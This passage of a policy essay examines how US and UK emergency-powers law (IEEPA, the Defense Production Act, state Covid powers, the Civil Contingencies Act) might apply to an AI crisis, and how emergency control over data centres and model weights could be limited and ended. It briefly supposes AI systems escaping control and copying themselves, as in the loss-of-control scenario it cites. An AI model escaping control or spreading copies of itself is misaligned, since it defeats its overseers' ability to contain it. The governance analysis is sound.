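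| Defense Production Act (1950) | Usually nothing | Make it put government orders first and answer questions about its business | Aims to increase production, and mostly lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | An emergency for radio, but war or a threat of war for wire networks | Close or take over its communications facilities | Congress had broadcasters and telephone companies in mind, and owners are due compensation |

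The first of these laws fits a foreign cyberattack much better than an escaped American system, because the escaped system would have come from an American laboratory. Judges have also limited the law. When Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, they blocked the ban partly because the law protects the exchange of information, and a chatbot company could make the same argument. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not let a president impose tariffs. Fair Observer's *US Supreme Court Curtails Presidential Emergency Powers* estimates that importers can reclaim about $175 billion in tariffs.

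Joe Biden's 2023 executive order already used the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report to the government. The Act is much better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop, although officials might try to take over computing capacity through their power to allocate materials and facilities. Section 706 of the Communications Act is harder still to apply. A data centre might count as part of a wire network, but a president would then have to proclaim a war or the threat of one.

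None of these laws clearly authorises the 30-day takeover of data centres described in the previous section. A president could claim inherent constitutional authority instead, as Harry Truman did in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and the owners got their mills back. A president might not need an emergency to act against a single AI model, since the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 under ordinary export law.

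### How an emergency ends

A declaration of national emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be very brief. In September 2024, Biden renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His notice, reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, said this was "because the terrorist threat continues". Trump gave the same reason in September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Congress is supposed to review each emergency every six months, but Truthout adds that earlier reports found no evidence that it had done so properly.

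Congress can also end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The original Act let Congress do this without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bind the executive in that way, and Congress changed the procedure two years later. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If every member votes, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators can keep the emergency in place.

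In the new Congress, Democrats will easily have the votes to pass a resolution ending an AI emergency, but to override a veto they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* (2026) describes the last prominent attempt, in 2019, when both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, falling 38 votes short. Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) describes that emergency as a way around a Congress that had repeatedly refused Trump the money he asked for.

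The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration since the Act took effect. At least 45 emergencies were in force in late June 2026, and 24 of them had lasted more than ten years. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property. Other counts are slightly higher, including the 48 in The Preamble's title.

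Little notes on the History Channel's website that many of the emergencies presidents keep renewing allow them to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. Freezing a Sudanese official's bank account poses very little threat to American democracy, so these renewals are weak evidence that a president could keep control of domestic data centres for decades. They are better evidence that a yearly deadline does little to limit a power when the person who benefits from it can renew it alone.

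The list also suggests that emergencies tend to end when they concern an event that people can see is over. Bush declared one after Hurricane Katrina in September 2005 and revoked it eight weeks later. Barack Obama declared one for swine flu in 2009, and nobody seems to have renewed it. The Covid-19 emergency lasted three years, until Congress passed a joint resolution that Biden signed in April 2023. The emergencies that have lasted for decades mostly concern an adversary or a continuing danger, such as Iran, terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons.

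A president could declare an AI emergency over a single event or a continuing threat. An emergency over one escaped system would have a natural end, when engineers had removed the last copy they could find, but one over "the malicious use of advanced AI" would not. AI already falls under an open-ended emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023 over the progress of certain countries in sensitive technologies, including AI, so that he could restrict American investment there. Two older emergencies cover foreign cyberattacks and the supply chain for communications technology, and all three were in force in June 2026.

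Export controls did return to a basis in legislation, but it took 17 years and did not end the emergency. In August 2001, when the main export control law was about to lapse, Bush declared an emergency to keep its rules in force. Presidents ran the system on that basis until 2018, when Congress passed the law that the Commerce Department would later use against Claude Fable 5. Yet Trump renewed the emergency as recently as August 2025, seven years after Congress had removed the main reason for it.

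### What happened to Covid-19 powers

The pandemic is a closer precedent for an AI crisis because governments used emergency powers against their own citizens and businesses. In the United States most of these powers belonged to state governors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, points out that many state laws let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property in almost any disaster, including a "man-made" one. A governor could use the same powers in an AI crisis.

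In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept extending her state of emergency under a 1945 law after the legislature declined to extend it. The state's supreme court struck the law down in October 2020. Within days, the state health department kept much of the policy in place by issuing new rules on masks and gatherings under a public health law.

Pennsylvania's legislators voted to end their governor's emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court ruled that he could veto their decision, as a president can veto Congress's. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the governor cannot veto a vote to end it sooner. Legislators ended the Covid-19 emergency the following month. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits on emergency powers. The Cato Institute complains that these reforms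 were reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers.

The emergencies did end, though often late. California's began in March 2020 and ended in February 2023, well over a year after the state had lifted most of its restrictions. It is hard to know how much the legal limits helped end the emergencies, because vaccines arrived, the disease became less deadly to most people, and voters grew tired of the rules at about the same time. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar states with strict and loose time limits.

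For Covid-19, the British government could have used the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 but relied instead on an older public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, which gave it more time and less frequent scrutiny. The 2004 Act lets ministers make emergency regulations almost as powerful as an Act of Parliament, including regulations to requisition property, but only if existing law would be too slow or too weak. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Ministers cannot use them to amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down.

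Trump did much the same with tariffs after the Supreme Court ruled against him. In *July 26, 2026*, Richardson (2026) describes how Trump turned to a trade law that allows emergency tariffs for 150 days. When the 150 days ran out in July, he announced tariffs on more than 60 countries under a different section of that law, one with no such deadline. The law professor Barry Appleton called the result "a permanent tariff without going to Congress".

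A time limit can still end one of a president's emergency powers, but the president may keep other means of control. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington under a provision that, as The Spokesman-Review reported, allowed it for 30 days. That control lapsed on schedule, but the National Guard troops he had sent to the city stayed. An official who lost an emergency power over AI companies could turn to export controls, procurement rules or the threat of prosecution. Legislators who want control to end would have to consider those laws too.

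### Why control over AI might be harder to return

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) makes the most detailed case that AI could make emergency rule permanent. Rozenshtein imagines foreign attackers making heavy use of AI against American power, banking or water systems. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and his own constitutional authority. AI systems start to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next crisis.

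Rozenshtein thinks emergencies used to end because wars ended and crises receded, but that AI will give hostile states and groups a lasting ability to attack, so the danger will never recede. His history is too reassuring. Permanent emergencies existed long before modern AI, and he mentions that the presidency operates under more than 40 continuing ones. The change would be a permanent emergency that reached into ordinary life at home, which sanctions on foreigners seldom do.

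Secrecy would make such an emergency hard to challenge. During the pandemic, anyone could look up how many people were in hospital, but after an AI crisis, the evidence that the danger had passed might consist of classified logs and tests on a captured system. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box", which means that even an AI system's designers cannot fully explain its decisions, and the government can classify whatever they do understand. He adds that a president's own AI systems might one day assess whether there is an emergency, which would give Congress even less to examine.

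A government would also need the cooperation of only a few executives at a handful of AI developers, whereas a lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people and becomes harder to enforce as they lose patience. The executives may depend on the same government for contracts, export licences and protection from lawsuits, and they might even welcome controls that kept out new competitors.

AI models are also unusually hard to give back. When the government returned the steel mills in 1952, the owners could see that they had them back. If officials copied a model's weights during an emergency, they could return the data centre and keep the file. An inspector could check the government's known computers but could not prove that no copy remained. Officials would be strongly tempted to keep one, because the best models are valuable to armies and intelligence agencies.

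Finally, governments use AI themselves, which could make a president less dependent on civil servants who can delay, object or refuse. Rozenshtein argues that this dependence has restrained presidents more than constitutional law has. He reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Rozenshtein expects later systems to check officials' memos against a president's known preferences, or to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and order enforcement automatically.

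The concern is reasonable, although these last examples are forecasts and sorting emails is a much smaller task than running a department. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to replace federal workers eventually, under this administration or another. Aschenbrenner trusted an elected government with superintelligence partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. If AI systems carried out more of the orders, fewer people could refuse.

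### Why control might return anyway

Courts have ended emergency control before, even in wartime. Rozenshtein says they usually defer to a president who invokes national security, though he counts the steel case and several rulings on detention after 2001 as exceptions. Since his lecture in October 2025, the Supreme Court has ruled against Trump's tariffs, and a federal judge has found one of the two designations of Anthropic unlawful. Kommersant cites a Brennan Center estimate that the Supreme Court sided with Trump in about 80 per cent of cases on emergency powers and other urgent matters, but this figure doesn't show how often he wins on emergency powers alone.

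Judges are also slow. Importers paid Trump's emergency tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. The government can refund tariffs with interest, but it cannot undo a year of monitoring or erase what officials have learned about how a model works. Lawsuits would therefore protect better against a long occupation of data centres than against what officials did there in the first week.

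Elections may be a more reliable remedy, because a new president can end an emergency without a vote in Congress. Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, but Trump reinstated it on his first day in 2025, so a later president can undo this remedy. It also depends on the emergency leaving elections intact. In Venezuela, according to The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*, Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in 2016, renewed it repeatedly and used it to rule by decree while sidelining the legislature. Rozenshtein fears a subtler problem in the United States, where a president could use AI to flood the public with personalised messages supporting his emergency.

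Companies can resist too. They have money, good lawyers, and customers who want their products back. Millions of people would notice if a popular AI service stayed offline, whereas few Americans notice when a president renews sanctions on Belarus. Pressure from customers may help explain why the suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. However, Aschenbrenner and Sanders worry most about unreleased models that companies use only for their own research. The pressure would be much weaker for those models, because no customer would miss them.

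A full takeover of a popular AI service would probably end sooner than a quiet arrangement between an intelligence agency and a laboratory. The quiet arrangement would anger fewer people and give courts less to review, and there may be no emergency declaration to expire.

### The Cato Institute's proposal

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed that legislators set limits on AI emergencies before the first one happens. The proposal, aimed mainly at state governors, would require objective, verifiable findings before a governor could declare an AI emergency. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough on its own. The findings might come from a technical body independent of the company involved and concern a specific incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid.

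An emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even a ratified emergency would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones.

| Rule | When legislators must approve | How long the emergency lasts | How legislators can end it |
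|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Never | One year, which the president can renew | A joint resolution, which the president can veto |
| Pennsylvania since 2021 | After 21 days | 21 days, unless the legislature extends it | A majority vote, with no veto |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Within seven days of receiving the regulations | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations | A vote of both Houses |
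| Cato Institute's proposal | Within about 14 days | A fixed period that legislators can renew | Refusing to ratify or renew it |

Ratification would make the biggest difference because an emergency's supporters, rather than its opponents, would have to gather votes. If Congress adopted such a rule for presidents, an emergency would need a majority in both chambers to continue, and 218 representatives could end one by voting no. Opponents now need 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president's party could still keep an emergency going if it controlled both chambers, but its members would have to vote for it publicly.

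*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to pass similar limits on presidents while it has the opportunity. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that Somin and another legal scholar, Joshua Braver, propose short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser, 2026) also calls for stronger checks on the presidency. Rozenshtein suggests that declarations should last 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, but he notes that a president can veto limits on his own power. Congress might avoid a veto by attaching the limits to a bill that the president badly wants, or by delaying them until his successor takes office. States can instead amend their constitutions, as Pennsylvania's voters did without needing the governor's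 consent.

The requirement for objective findings is harder to put into practice. An independent body could confirm that the grid had failed, but it would need access to a company's logs to establish that an AI system had caused the failure. If the company refused or the government classified the logs, the body could not do its work. A good statute would give it that access in advance and let it report to legislators in private.

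The proposed limits on powers would also prevent some potentially useful interventions. The Cato Institute would not let officials commandeer property, which would rule out a 30-day takeover of data centres even if a company were hiding the spread of a dangerous system. Legislators who think such a takeover might be necessary could write a narrower power that, for example, allows officials to disconnect named machines but forbids them to copy models, read customers' files or use the computers for anything else.

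### Planning the response

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) were more worried that the federal government would act too late. They examined three scenarios: a company loses control of a system that is automating AI research, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a company publishes a model that people can use to make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether officials would detect the danger, whether the warning would reach someone senior, and whether that person could respond in time.

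Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every stage. A worried employee might not know whom to call, and an official who received the warning might not understand why a system that speeds up AI research threatens national security. They recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and government auditors inside the companies. They also want an AI emergency preparedness office, written plans with clear triggers, and regular drills. Most of this is ordinary administration, and Congress could fund it without giving anyone emergency powers.

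Their plan for the loss-of-control scenario is more drastic. They recommend that the government halt development of the system, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours of detecting warning signs. Over the following "weeks to years", they think the United States would likely nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with other countries. They do not specify which law would permit the halt or what would have to happen before private development could resume, so officials could take control without instructions for giving it up.

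Some of their proposals could still help end an emergency. Auditors who had worked inside a company before the crisis would know its systems and could help judge whether the danger had passed. The written plans could include a condition for ending control alongside each condition for starting it. If a plan called for halting development once a model passed a certain test of self-copying, it could also state which safeguards the company must demonstrate before restarting.

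### Whether limits would cost too much time

Critics of such limits can argue that an AI emergency might move faster than a legislature. The Cato Institute answers that none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. Legislators would vote only afterwards, on whether the emergency should continue. British law works the same way and also provides for Parliament to return within five days if it is in recess. A similar rule would matter in the United States, where the House spent weeks away from Washington during the alarms of autumn 2026.

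Requiring ratification could still do some harm. Legislators might be deadlocked on the fourteenth day while engineers were still removing copies of a dangerous system. A statute could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline and allowing a few extra days for an orderly handover. Protecting legislators from pressure would be harder, because members who had seen frightening classified evidence might approve almost anything.

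For a fast-moving AI system, 14 days may be too long to wait for a vote. Officials could copy every important model in a seized data centre on the first afternoon, and a vote two weeks later would not retrieve the files. Restrictions on what officials may do therefore matter more than the deadline during the first days. They cause little delay if legislators write them in advance. An official who already knows that she may disconnect a server but not copy it can act at once, and will probably be faster than one who has to ask lawyers which old law might apply.

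### Whether planning makes emergencies seem normal

Preparing for emergency control also carries a political risk. The Cato Institute warns that fear of AI could "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before any emergency has occurred. Wæver similarly argued that people keep an issue in the security category by talking about it as a security matter. If officials rehearse nationalising AI every year, they may come to see it as the natural response to bad news, and companies may start to act as if it had already been decided.

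The National Emergencies Act gives this worry some support. Congress passed it to end emergencies that had been in force for years, some since the Great Depression, and to set a clear procedure for emergencies. By June 2026 presidents had made at least 89 declarations under it. The procedure may have made emergencies easier to declare, but the lack of one had not prevented the long emergencies that Congress was trying to end.

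Without a plan for an AI crisis, officials would have to improvise with laws on tariffs, telephones and floods. The breadth of these laws would tempt officials to use them, and courts could spend months deciding what their vague terms allow. A narrow statute would bring the response closer to ordinary politics, because legislators would have debated its limits calmly before the crisis. It would also give the public a definite standard for holding officials to account, which a general duty to protect the nation does not.

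Whether the planning normalises emergencies probably depends on what officials practise. If a drill ends once the government has taken control, officials learn only how to take it. Wasil and colleagues want drills to expose weak points in the government's response, and giving back control is likely to be one. Officials could also practise returning the data centre to its owners, destroying the government's copies of the weights in front of an outside inspector, and explaining to a legislative committee everything they had done.
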